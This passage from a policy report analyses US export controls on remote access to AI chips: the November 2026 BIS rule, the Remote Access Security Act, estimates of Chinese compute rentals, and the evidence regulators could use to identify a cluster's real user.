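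Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and the first reporting cycle starts on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company that can bring chips into Malaysia for its general business without a licence still needs one to use them for ByteDance on a large scale.

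The table shows how both requirements apply to new shipments, assuming that each cluster exceeds the threshold and that the supplier knows who will use it.

| New cluster | Licence because of the user | Licence because of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Indosat in Indonesia, for INF | Yes | Yes |
| Indosat in Indonesia, for Indonesian customers | No | Yes |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia, for ByteDance | Yes | No, if the supplier files the reports |
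| An American cloud company in Malaysia, for American customers | No | No, if the supplier files the reports |
| Datasection in Japan, for Tencent | Yes | No |

The second and fourth rows show that American companies have a commercial advantage. Indosat has to wait for BIS to approve a cluster for Indonesian hospitals, while an American competitor could install the same machines once its supplier had arranged to file a monthly form. Gayed writes that BIS favours American companies in five fast-growing markets, and he is right about the effect. BIS can defend the difference on enforcement grounds, because it can more easily penalise a company with its headquarters and most of its assets in the United States.

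A licence application also gives BIS a chance to examine an intermediary before the chips leave. This would have been useful with Megaspeed, because officials began investigating its ownership only after it had started buying chips. But an application for a new cluster can't list customers the owner hasn't found yet, so BIS will need licence conditions or later reports to identify them.

Owners may respond by installing GPUs in other countries. Aolani plans to install its next 22,000 in Malaysia and the Philippines. The chips in Malaysia need a licence whoever uses them, but the Philippines is not one of the five countries. Putting more of the chips there would let Aolani avoid the country requirement, but not section 744.24.

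The third part of the rule covers chip manufacturing. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and are therefore restricted, unless the designer can prove otherwise. BIS has left designers from countries subject to a licence requirement with fewer ways to rebut that presumption. A Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia's chips will find it harder to have a foreign foundry make a replacement.

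### Clusters that were already running

Section 744.24 also applies to services that began before the rule. A data centre that was already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Gayed gives the last day as 17 February 2027. BIS must grant the licence by then, so even an owner who applies in time depends on how quickly BIS works. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

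The deadline applies to Indosat if INF still uses more than four of the racks in Jakarta. It also applies to Datasection if its undisclosed customer is Chinese, because Datasection's existing service appears to be far above the threshold.

The threat of "future export restrictions" suits BIS because an American agency would struggle to make a Japanese company switch off machines it already owns, but could much more easily stop it from buying replacements. Any cloud company that wants to stay in business will need new chips within a few years. The threat is weakest against an owner that has recovered its costs and does not plan to expand.

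BIS also commented on the legal status of earlier deployments, and Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable". One likely dispute is over what the older ultimate-parent test covered. BIS says existing law requires a licence for chips "for entities headquartered in" China. On a broad reading, chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to ByteDance were "for" ByteDance, so exporting them has required a licence since November 2023.

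There are good arguments against that reading. In its opinions of 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told cloud companies that selling computing power was outside the export rules. BIS also calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls", but there would have been little to extend if those controls had already covered large rentals. The test in the 2025 text, copied in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, applied to parties to the transaction, such as the purchaser, the consignee and the end-user. ByteDance would be neither purchaser nor consignee of a Malaysian company's chips. BIS could argue that ByteDance was the end-user, but this would be a surprising use of the term after 17 years of contrary advice about cloud services.

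BIS's guidance of May 2026 includes a temporary allowance for existing chips, which covers those that operators might have received without a required licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*. But the allowance applies only to "bona fide" operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the export rules, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains. An owner could therefore safely keep its machines running in June without knowing whether BIS thought the original purchase was legal.

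The dispute matters most to suppliers such as Aivres, which could face penalties for past shipments if the broad reading prevails. An owner that applies for a licence now will also have to describe its existing service to the agency that might investigate it.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS normally drafts chip controls itself, then asks other parts of the government for comments. But it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. The phrase "Super Intelligence" comes from an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", and does not affect which chips the rule covers.

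Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that the wording showed "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot. The announcement proves who wrote the rule but not why, though McGuire's explanation is plausible given Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's public complaints about Commerce.

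The disagreement could affect how the rule works in practice. BIS still has to process the applications, interpret terms such as "linked" and "robust", and decide which violations to pursue. Because it reviews applications case by case, its leaders could approve most of them if they dislike the rule, or refuse most of them if they want to show that they are tough on Chinese access, without changing the text.

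### Host countries and industry

BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It said it could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system, and could add the companies involved to the Entity List. This gives Malaysia and Singapore a reason to cooperate beyond concern for any one data centre.

Cooperation is limited, however. Malaysia's advice to data centres later in November covered only Megaspeed and the other newly listed companies, and Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A data centre in either country can comply with local law and still violate section 744.24. BIS would need local help to inspect it.

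Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the public comments on it, and relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual consultation. Companies can ask BIS for changes until 19 January 2027, only 29 days before the licence deadline for existing services. An operator that thinks BIS has set the threshold too low, or defined linked data centres too broadly, will probably have to apply for a licence under the present terms while it argues for different ones.

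## Rentals inside the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

The November rule limits how much computing power a Malaysian data centre can provide to ByteDance without a licence, but an American cloud company can rent the same chips in Virginia to ByteDance without BIS's approval. In December 2026 the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimated that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips came from data centres in the United States (Rogelberg 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

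ByteDance accounted for most of that share. The Center expected it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of the year, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Even 10,000 would be more than 30 times what a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

### Why a domestic sale or rental is not an export

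American export law covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but the 2018 export control law describes an in-country transfer as an "in-country transfer outside the United States". So if a cloud company in Texas stops renting servers to an American start-up and rents them to ByteDance instead, it has made no transfer in the legal sense. The same change in Malaysia could require a licence.

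The November rule also applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in a Texas data centre, even though it refers to data centres "wherever located".

The buyer's ownership does not affect whether a sale inside the United States needs a licence, because the ultimate-parent test covers destinations outside the country, as Tolomia (2026) notes in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. A supplier would need a licence to deliver B200s to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. If a ByteDance subsidiary in Delaware bought the same chips for a data centre in Virginia, the seller would need a licence only if it knew that the chips would later go abroad or serve a prohibited use.

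A "deemed export" occurs when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. It requires a licence if sending the same material to that person's home country would require one. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that BIS interpreted this rule narrowly for cloud companies. In 2011, BIS advised that a provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. A customer who rents a GPU receives even less controlled information, since running a program on a chip does not reveal the chip's design.

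The customer can usually send the results abroad too. Suppose ByteDance trains a model in Virginia and downloads it in Beijing. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, the cloud company is not the exporter of what its customer creates and sends abroad. ByteDance might need a licence if the download contained controlled technology, but BIS abolished its separate classification for model weights in November 2026, so an ordinary language model would generally not count as controlled technology.

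### How analysts estimate remote use

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that the four largest American providers gave no figures when asked. Analysts therefore estimate the amount by adding up the deals they know about, or by starting with all the chips sold and subtracting those that Chinese customers could not be renting.

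The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak speed at eight-bit calculations divided by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5, so 60,000 Blackwell chips are roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a lot when a model answers users' questions. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15, although ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than an H100 for that work.

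ChinaTalk made its estimate by adding up deals. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, narrow for INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta and very wide for ByteDance's cluster with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. It used tender documents and other reports to set ranges for American, European and other Asian sites, and included a multiplier for undiscovered deals. It then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, which gave a median total of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents.

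King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, used both methods. Reported deals gave a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. King then subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million, and the capacity that American frontier labs use at cloud companies, which left 11 million. Sorting through the smaller buyers lowered the upper bound to about 9 million.

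| Estimate | What it counts | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | Chinese rentals in public reports | May 2026 | 670,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Reported rentals and an allowance for undiscovered ones | Spring 2026 | 1,026,000 (600,000 to 1.8 million) |
| King, upper bound | All chips available to rent, whoever uses them | May 2026 | 9 million |
| Center for Technology and Statecraft | ByteDance's rentals in the United States only | End of 2026 | About 150,000 (25,000 to 500,000) |

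The 9 million figure is a ceiling because Chinese companies would have to rent every chip on the market to reach it. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher, which could be due to the multiplier or a larger guess for the Johor cluster. The two analysts relied on much of the same reporting, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation.

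The Center's figures also imply a total of about 1.15 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The lower total assumes that ByteDance's 150,000 make up the whole American share, which is 13% of the total. The higher one assumes that they make up only slightly more than half of that share. Both totals are above ChinaTalk's median, but the Center's figures are for the end of 2026, after more clusters were due to open.

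The 13% figure is very uncertain because estimates of ByteDance's American rentals are too. If ByteDance is the only Chinese customer in the United States and foreign rentals stay at about 1 million H100-equivalents, the Center's range for ByteDance implies an American share of 2% to 33%.

Rogelberg also reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese investment in the use of American data centres would reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At the $27,000 a year that Datasection charges for a B200, 60,000 chips would cost about $1.6 billion a year, and 200,000 would cost $5.4 billion. The forecast may be higher because SemiAnalysis counted several years of commitments, or because ByteDance and others are renting far more than the Center thinks.

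A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from demand, estimating how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, owned and rented combined. The analyst described this method as less precise and allowed that both totals could be wrong. Even if 2.8 million is right, the estimate of rented chips depends on how many chips smugglers brought in. ChinaTalk put that number at 452,000, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Combining Epoch AI's median with ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips would leave about 780,000 for rentals.

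### Is the total large?

Chinese remote use is small compared with the computing power of American developers. King's subtraction implies that the American frontier labs use about 5 million H100-equivalents at cloud companies, almost five times ChinaTalk's median estimate for all Chinese rentals. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

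Chinese companies, however, rent 36% of the computing power in ChinaTalk's total, which is more than they get from all the chips China has made itself. Much of this rented computing power comes from Blackwell chips that Chinese companies generally cannot buy.

Because of latency, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training. Latency is a reasonable concern if a company trains one model across distant sites, but the delay between Beijing and a single cluster in Johor matters little once the training data is on the cluster. Tan (2026) writes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that Alibaba and ByteDance have used chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

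### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the 2018 law. Its definition has four main parts:

- A foreign person uses an item through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- That person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The item is subject to American jurisdiction.
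- The Secretary of Commerce determines that the item's use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Latham & Watkins explains that everything in the United States is generally subject to American jurisdiction, as are American products abroad. BIS could therefore require a licence when ByteDance logs in to a server in Virginia, even if no chip moves and no foreign data centre changes its use.

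The term "foreign person" may leave a gap. American export law generally treats a company formed in the United States as American, even if it has a Chinese parent. If ByteDance's Delaware subsidiary owned a cluster in Virginia, engineers in Beijing who logged in would be foreign persons, but American employees in California who trained a model on it and sent the results to Beijing might not be. BIS would have to address such cases in its rules, perhaps by treating the parent as the user.

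The bill covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This excludes very little, since a customer who logs in to a rented server does so on purpose. The bill also says it does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases.

| Arrangement | Rules in December 2026 | What BIS could do under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's American subsidiary buys chips for Virginia | No export licence | Require a licence for access by foreign staff, but probably not for the purchase |
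| ByteDance rents chips in Virginia | No export licence | Require a licence for the access |
| ByteDance rents chips in Norway | Licence above the November threshold | Require a licence for the access itself |

The Act would not ban any of these arrangements. BIS would have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and amounts of computing power need a licence. It could limit the regulations to GPUs or cover many other products. The version the House first passed in 2024 mentioned quantum computers, and the current Senate version mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance.

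Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, how its regulations address it, and the regulations' effect on the American economy. It would not need the committees' approval, but it also would not have to issue any regulations. If Commerce resisted the November rule as strongly as McGuire believes, it might be slow to use a wider power.

Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote training. BIS has since found a way to require one abroad by regulating the chips that a data centre uses. A company that challenged the November rule in court could quote McCormick's statement as evidence that Congress had not given BIS this power. Passing the Act would largely settle that argument and would also cover American sites.

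### The bill's progress

The House passed its first version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the bill again in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0 that month. McCormick introduced the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) on 17 December with fellow Republican Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The full House passed Lawler's bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

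Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists no later step for the House bill. Latham & Watkins gave it "a fair chance" of eventually becoming law, but it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The same committee questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December and was due to hear from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December, so its members have had reason to revisit remote access.

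### Where Chinese customers might go

The November rule gives Chinese companies a reason to rent in the United States, because its licence requirement does not cover large rentals there. Konstantin Pilz, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Fortune that American data centres offer predictable access, unlike smuggling. But no public evidence yet shows that ByteDance has moved work there because of the rule, and the Center's estimate covers contracts that may predate it.

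Before November, ByteDance also used more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through Nscale, a British cloud company, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance in its filings for an American share sale, and a supporting document listed only Spring as a significant customer.

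Locating the GPUs in Norway avoids the licences that BIS requires for Malaysia and four other countries, but not the rule on Chinese users. At 36,000 TPP each, 2,000 B200s total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Nscale would need a licence to continue unless an exemption applied. Moving to Europe would help ByteDance more if it split its work among unrelated providers, each below the threshold.

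Chinese companies have also reserved capacity in Southeast Asia on the five-to-seven-year contracts that Tan describes. A customer that expects new restrictions has reason to sign early, but so does any customer when chips are scarce. These contracts secure the machines and the price, but they don't guarantee that the customer can keep using the machines, because the November rule applies to existing services. Contracts for machines in Virginia would carry the same risk if BIS wrote a similar rule under the Act. Latham & Watkins therefore advises cloud companies and their customers to plan for a sudden loss of access and to put protections in their contracts.

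SemiAnalysis published its forecast after the rule took effect and still expected the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. After BIS issued its guidance in May, Asia Times cited some Chinese commentators who expected tighter enforcement to hurt in the short run but thought companies would later find other routes. Pilz expects smugglers to shift from Southeast Asia towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

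### Consistency with the controls on chips

Supporters of restriction argue that the United States should not rent to Chinese companies what it refuses to sell them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS listed concerns including better weapons, cyberespionage and disinformation, and a model trained in Virginia could help with any of these as much as one trained in Johor.

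Huang told the senators that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, but that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He is right that the policy was deliberate, since BIS had set it out in writing, but that does not make it a good policy for chips that BIS considers too dangerous to sell.

Renting chips to Chinese companies is less risky than selling them, because a cloud company can disconnect a customer in minutes, while the United States cannot recover chips that are already in Beijing. This is an argument for treating rentals and sales differently. The United States also now approves some sales of H200s to China. A consistent policy might allow Chinese companies to rent H200s while restricting Blackwell chips, but the November threshold is based only on total computing power.

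Some supporters also see the controls as a way to make AI development safer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places Anthropic among those who think AI may soon be able to build its own successors. On this view, the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too, and restricting computing power is one of the few ways to make that happen. The argument depends on how close such AI is and on how large a lead the controls preserve.

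Rhodium estimated that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would increase American computing power from 6 times China's to 12 times in 2027. Rhodium combined the three measures, so it is unclear how much of the increase would come from enforcement against remote access.

### What the United States can learn from customers on its soil

The alternative in Rhodium's analysis is to steer Chinese customers towards the large American cloud companies. This would let the United States keep the revenue, know more about the customers, and cut them off in a crisis. The US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. Rogelberg notes that Tan considers this the likely reason Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries.

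This preference suggests that the advantage is real but may be limited. A company that expects surveillance in Virginia can run its least sensitive work there. Some of ByteDance's American rentals may simply support TikTok, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of the app's American business.

The government may also know less than this argument assumes. American cloud companies do not have to routinely report their Chinese customers, because Commerce never finalized the customer checks it proposed in 2024. ChinaTalk recommends a similar scheme so that officials can at least measure how much computing power Chinese companies use. The government could require such reports without banning the rentals, which would give it better evidence on whether a ban is worthwhile.

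### Sales, Chinese chips and retaliation

Cloud companies would lose Chinese customers under a strict rule, but they could probably replace them while computing power is scarce. SpaceX, for example, told SEC staff that it could easily find another use for the machines covered by its lease to Anthropic. The loss would be greater in a glut, when an American owner might have no other customer for 60,000 chips.

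Huang and others argue that, in the longer term, restrictions encourage China to develop its own chips and cause the United States to lose influence. Sun (2026) agrees in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* replies that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain.

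China has promoted its own chips even when American ones were available. Chinese officials discouraged approved purchases of H200s to support domestic manufacturers, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. eWeek attributes ByteDance's turn towards Chinese chips to policy rather than to any sign that they had caught up with American ones. Chinese officials would probably keep promoting domestic chips even without US restrictions on rentals, though restrictions could speed up the effort.

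The table gives an idea of how much that would matter. It shows American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use in Rhodium's scenarios for 2030.

| American policy | China struggles to make more chips | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rentals go through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

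On these figures, strict controls leave the United States at least as far ahead, even if they cause China to succeed where it would otherwise have struggled. Huang's argument holds only if China does better than Rhodium's optimistic case, or if American influence over Chinese customers is worth more than a larger lead. The figures assume strict enforcement, but Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy is more likely.

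One reason is fear of Chinese retaliation. The United States suspended the affiliates rule in return for access to rare earths, and BIS released the remote access rule only days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Because the Act would leave BIS to write the detailed regulations, a president could trade them away in the same way. Congress would have to write the licence requirement into the law itself to prevent this.

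### The burden on cloud companies and host countries

Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects a rule on remote access to require cloud companies to carry out enhanced due diligence, verify customers and keep records of individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, also expects more know-your-customer checks, and describes a trade-off between security and commercial competitiveness. Congress could limit the compliance burden by confining the Act to large amounts of computing power. The House text has no such threshold, though BIS could set one.

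The November rule already burdens host countries such as Malaysia, which could lose investment if its data centres cannot serve ByteDance and could face American penalties if it tolerates evasion. Its government could fairly object that American cloud companies may serve the same customer without a licence, as long as the chips stay in the United States. Supporters of the Act can answer that it would let BIS end this difference, though BIS would have to apply the same threshold in both countries to do so.

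## How a regulator could identify who a cluster serves

A licence rule for remote access works only if officials can find out who uses the chips. They can ask the cloud company, but it may depend on the customer for most of its income, or know only the reseller that pays the bill. Officials can test its answer against five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|
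| Shares and directors | The company, company registries, firms that supply nominees | Registries and police where the company is registered |
| Money | Banks, lenders, auditors, suppliers | Courts, tax offices and financial crime units; securities regulators if the company is listed |
| Contract terms | The owner, the customer, intermediaries, lenders | Courts in the host country; BIS, as a condition of a licence |
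| Operations | The operator, the landlord, network carriers | Courts, police and telecoms regulators in the host country |
| Physical facts | Chip and server makers, the landlord, the electricity company | Customs and energy regulators in the host country |

BIS can subpoena any of these records from companies in the United States, and American export rules require exporters to keep their records for five years. To get records from abroad, BIS usually needs the company's consent or the host government's help. It can also refuse licences to a company that will not share its records, which may be a more practical threat than a subpoena.

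### Shares and directors

Share records identify who can replace a company's managers or sell the company. They can also connect a cluster's owner to its customer, for example through a director who sits on both boards.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review foreign investors in US data centres. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns developers that even a minority stake may prompt a review. But a Chinese company that only rents chips in Virginia generally makes no investment that CFIUS could review. WilmerHale separately advises operators to check their tenants and cloud customers.

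Nominee directors, offshore holding companies and passive investors are common in honest businesses, so finding one should barely change an official's view of who a cluster serves. Shareholder records contain few trade secrets, but they can reveal people's wealth and home addresses, so a confidential search does less harm than a public register.

### Money

Payments are usually better evidence than share ownership, because few intermediaries can afford a large cluster alone. Alibaba's deposits with Megaspeed, for example, came close to the full price of the racks. A lender's credit file on the customer may be even more useful.

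Ordinary deals produce similar records. Anchor tenants pay deposits, and new cloud companies often start with one customer. A supplier may provide a guarantee, as Broadcom does for the chips that Anthropic leases.

A customer's share of the owner's revenue can overstate or understate how much of a cluster the customer uses. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 but apparently provided only about a third of SpaceX's quarterly revenue, because SpaceX has other large businesses. An official who looked only for companies with one dominant customer would have missed that cluster.

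Dollar payments between foreign companies often pass through an American bank, so American authorities can trace some of them without foreign help. Bank records contain prices and the payments of unrelated customers, but officials could limit the intrusion by asking only for large payments connected with one cluster.

### Contract terms

A contract shows whether the owner is free to serve anyone else. The most informative terms give the customer exclusive use, a veto over other tenants or an option to buy the chips. But a bank or hospital may want exclusive use for security reasons, and many large customers ask for first refusal on new capacity. Lenders may also demand the right to bring in a new operator if the owner defaults, which takes control from the owner without giving it to the customer.

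Officials need every contract in the chain. For example, Datasection rents its capacity to NowNaw in Tokyo, so officials would also have to read NowNaw's agreement with the company behind it.

Contracts contain valuable trade secrets, including prices and expansion plans. Officials rarely need the prices to identify the user, so they could accept a copy with the prices blacked out, or a certificate from an independent auditor who has read the whole contract.

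### Operations

Usage records are the most direct evidence of who takes a cluster's output, and they are more current than a contract signed two years ago. Providers already keep billing records, as Heim and colleagues point out, so an official could, without seeing any code, ask how many chip-hours each account used last month.

The account may still belong to a reseller. Administrator accounts, building passes and support requests can help identify the company whose engineers work on the cluster. But on a bare-metal service, any customer's engineers have administrator access, and a provider may hire outside staff simply because it is small.

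Network traffic is harder to interpret. Suppose a cluster in Johor exchanges a lot of data with an office in Beijing. The office may belong to the strategic user, to one of forty tenants, or to a Malaysian company with programmers in China. A connection's apparent origin also does not prove where the user is.

This evidence intrudes the most on privacy. Traffic records can expose individual employees and the customer's own clients, and the contents of the traffic could expose the model. Officials generally need only the volumes and endpoints of the traffic to identify a main user.

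They would need much more to check a claim such as INF Tech's, that it does no military research. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which uses protections in the hardware, might eventually let customers prove such claims without revealing the rest of their work, but say it needs further research and development.

### Physical facts

Serial numbers and sales records can show whether the chips are where the owner says. Electricity use sets a rough limit on how many are running. At about two kilowatts per chip, the 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would need 72 megawatts. If the site drew only 20 megawatts, about 10,000 chips could be running at full power. The others might be somewhere else, or they might be idle or waiting for cooling equipment.

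A cluster's power use gives only a slight hint about whom it serves. Chips that train one model together tend to draw more or less power at the same moments, while the fluctuations from separate customers' jobs partly cancel out, which makes total power use smoother. However, a single company answering millions of users' questions can also have smooth power use.

Physical records reveal fewer trade secrets than contracts do, but a list of sites could help an attacker. WilmerHale notes that drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

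### How far two signals can take a regulator

Invented figures can show how the evidence adds up. Suppose a regulator examines 2,000 clusters, of which 100 (5%) are ghost clusters. A warning signal, such as a very large advance payment, appears in 80% of the ghost clusters and 10% of the others.

| Group | Ghost clusters | Other clusters | Chance that a cluster in the group is a ghost cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
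| All clusters | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Those with the first signal | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Those with both signals, if the signals are independent | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Those with both signals, if the signals are linked | 72 | 95 | 43% |

The first signal flags more than twice as many ordinary clusters as ghost clusters (190 and 80), because ordinary clusters are far more common (1,900 and 100). The signal is eight times as frequent among ghost clusters, so it multiplies the odds (the ratio of ghost clusters to others) by eight, from 1:19 to 8:19. A second independent signal of the same strength multiplies the odds by eight again, to 64:19.

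The last row is for the case where the second signal often accompanies the first for innocent reasons. Among clusters with the first signal, the second appears in 90% of the ghost clusters and 50% of the others, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

Real signals are linked because one fact can produce several of them. When a young cloud company signs its first large customer, it may receive an advance payment, borrow against the contract, set up a dedicated configuration and become dangerously dependent on one source of revenue. These are closer to one signal than to four. An official who treated them as four independent signals of the strength in the example would overestimate the chance of a ghost cluster, putting it above 99%.

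Records from different organisations are more useful together because each could expose errors in the other. For example, a regulator could compare a bank's record of who paid with an operator's record of who used the chips. These two records are still not fully independent, since an ordinary anchor tenant may both pay early and use the chips heavily.

Several signals can also be missing for the same reason. A company that hides its customer's payments will probably try to hide the customer's role in operations too, so several records with no trace of a customer are weaker evidence than they seem that the company runs the cluster for itself.

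The assumed share of ghost clusters matters as much as the signals. If only 1% of clusters were ghost clusters, a cluster with two independent signals would have a 39% chance of being one. Nobody knows the real share, but it is probably higher among small cloud companies whose orders far exceed their assets, so regulators could sensibly start there.

Even a 77% chance justifies only questions or an inspection, not a penalty. A positive result also doesn't mean that anyone broke the law. For example, Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 would set off several of these signals. Officials would still need to know where the user is headquartered, how many chips it uses and where those chips are.

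### Registers and main-user declarations

Several proposals would give regulators such information routinely. They differ in whether they identify a user or only locate chips.

| Proposal | Would it identify the user? | Would it locate the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Only if owners must also name customers | Yes, if owners report honestly |
| Declaration of the main user | Yes, if the declaration covers resellers' customers | No |
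| Reporting as a licence condition | Yes, if the condition covers customers | Yes, if the condition covers serial numbers |
| Exchange of data between governments | Possibly, by combining records | Possibly, through customs and site records |
| Chip location verification | No | Yes, approximately |

A basic register would list each large cluster's site, owner, operator and chips. Governments could set the minimum size at BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP, or higher for a shorter list. They could then compare the register with suppliers' sales and look for chips that were sold but not listed. This would have helped to explain the gap between Megaspeed's imports and its known data centre space. In Jakarta, however, the register would have listed Indosat as the owner and would not have mentioned INF.

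A declaration of the main user would fill that gap. For example, the owner could name every customer that had reserved more than a quarter of a cluster, state the length of each contract, and say whether each customer was acting for someone else. The owner would have to update the declaration when any of these details changed.

Most of the owners in the documented cases could have completed such a form easily. Indosat knew that INF was its customer, and Datasection knows which company it is keeping anonymous. Officials lacked the information mainly because nobody was required to provide it, so asking owners directly might reveal more than an elaborate search for warning signs.

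An owner could still lie, or accept a reseller's lie. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that American and European plans for AI rules had no practical system of spot checks. Random audits of declarations against usage records would make lying riskier. A false declaration would also be easier to prosecute than concealed control, because the prosecutor could compare a written statement with the facts. If the owner also had to give the declaration to its chip supplier, a lie might count as fraud even in countries such as Singapore that do not enforce American export controls.

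Customers would object that the declarations revealed their plans. Confidential filings may also become public, as the House committee's release of licence data showed. Owners could report shares in broad bands, such as 25% to 50%, and leave out prices. The host government could hold the names itself and release them only when another government gave a reason for asking.

### Licence conditions and foreign records

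BIS could require regular reports on customers as a condition of its licences. An owner that wanted more chips later would have a strong reason to comply. The H200 policy already requires a list of certain remote customers at the time of application, and regular reports would show whether the list had changed.

The November 2026 rule gives BIS many more licences to which it could attach such a reporting condition. A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it knows that a data centre will serve Chinese companies on a large scale, so BIS would learn mostly about users whom someone has already identified. A condition on the separate licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would be more useful, because that licence applies whoever the user is and the condition could reveal one that BIS did not expect. That condition would not cover chips that arrived without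 a licence, or a cluster in Japan whose owner says it has no Chinese customers.

Several governments may each have access to part of the evidence about who such a cluster serves. Japanese authorities can examine Datasection and NowNaw. Australian authorities can examine the site in Sydney and the imports that supply it. Taiwan can ask Inventec about the servers, and the United States can ask Nvidia about the chips. If all four shared what they found, they could probably trace the chain as far as the undisclosed customer.

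Bank secrecy and data protection laws limit this kind of exchange, and so do national interests. A government that wants data centre investment may not want to give the US government a list of the data centres' best customers. Heim and colleagues warn that if only some countries adopt strict oversight, AI work may move to the others.

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends closer enforcement work with allies and technical tools that protect privacy and address partners' concerns about sovereignty. Egan also warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to buy from other suppliers. Partners might more readily accept a limited exchange of information. For example, Malaysia could confirm that no customer of a certain cluster had a Chinese parent company, without naming them.

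### Chip location verification

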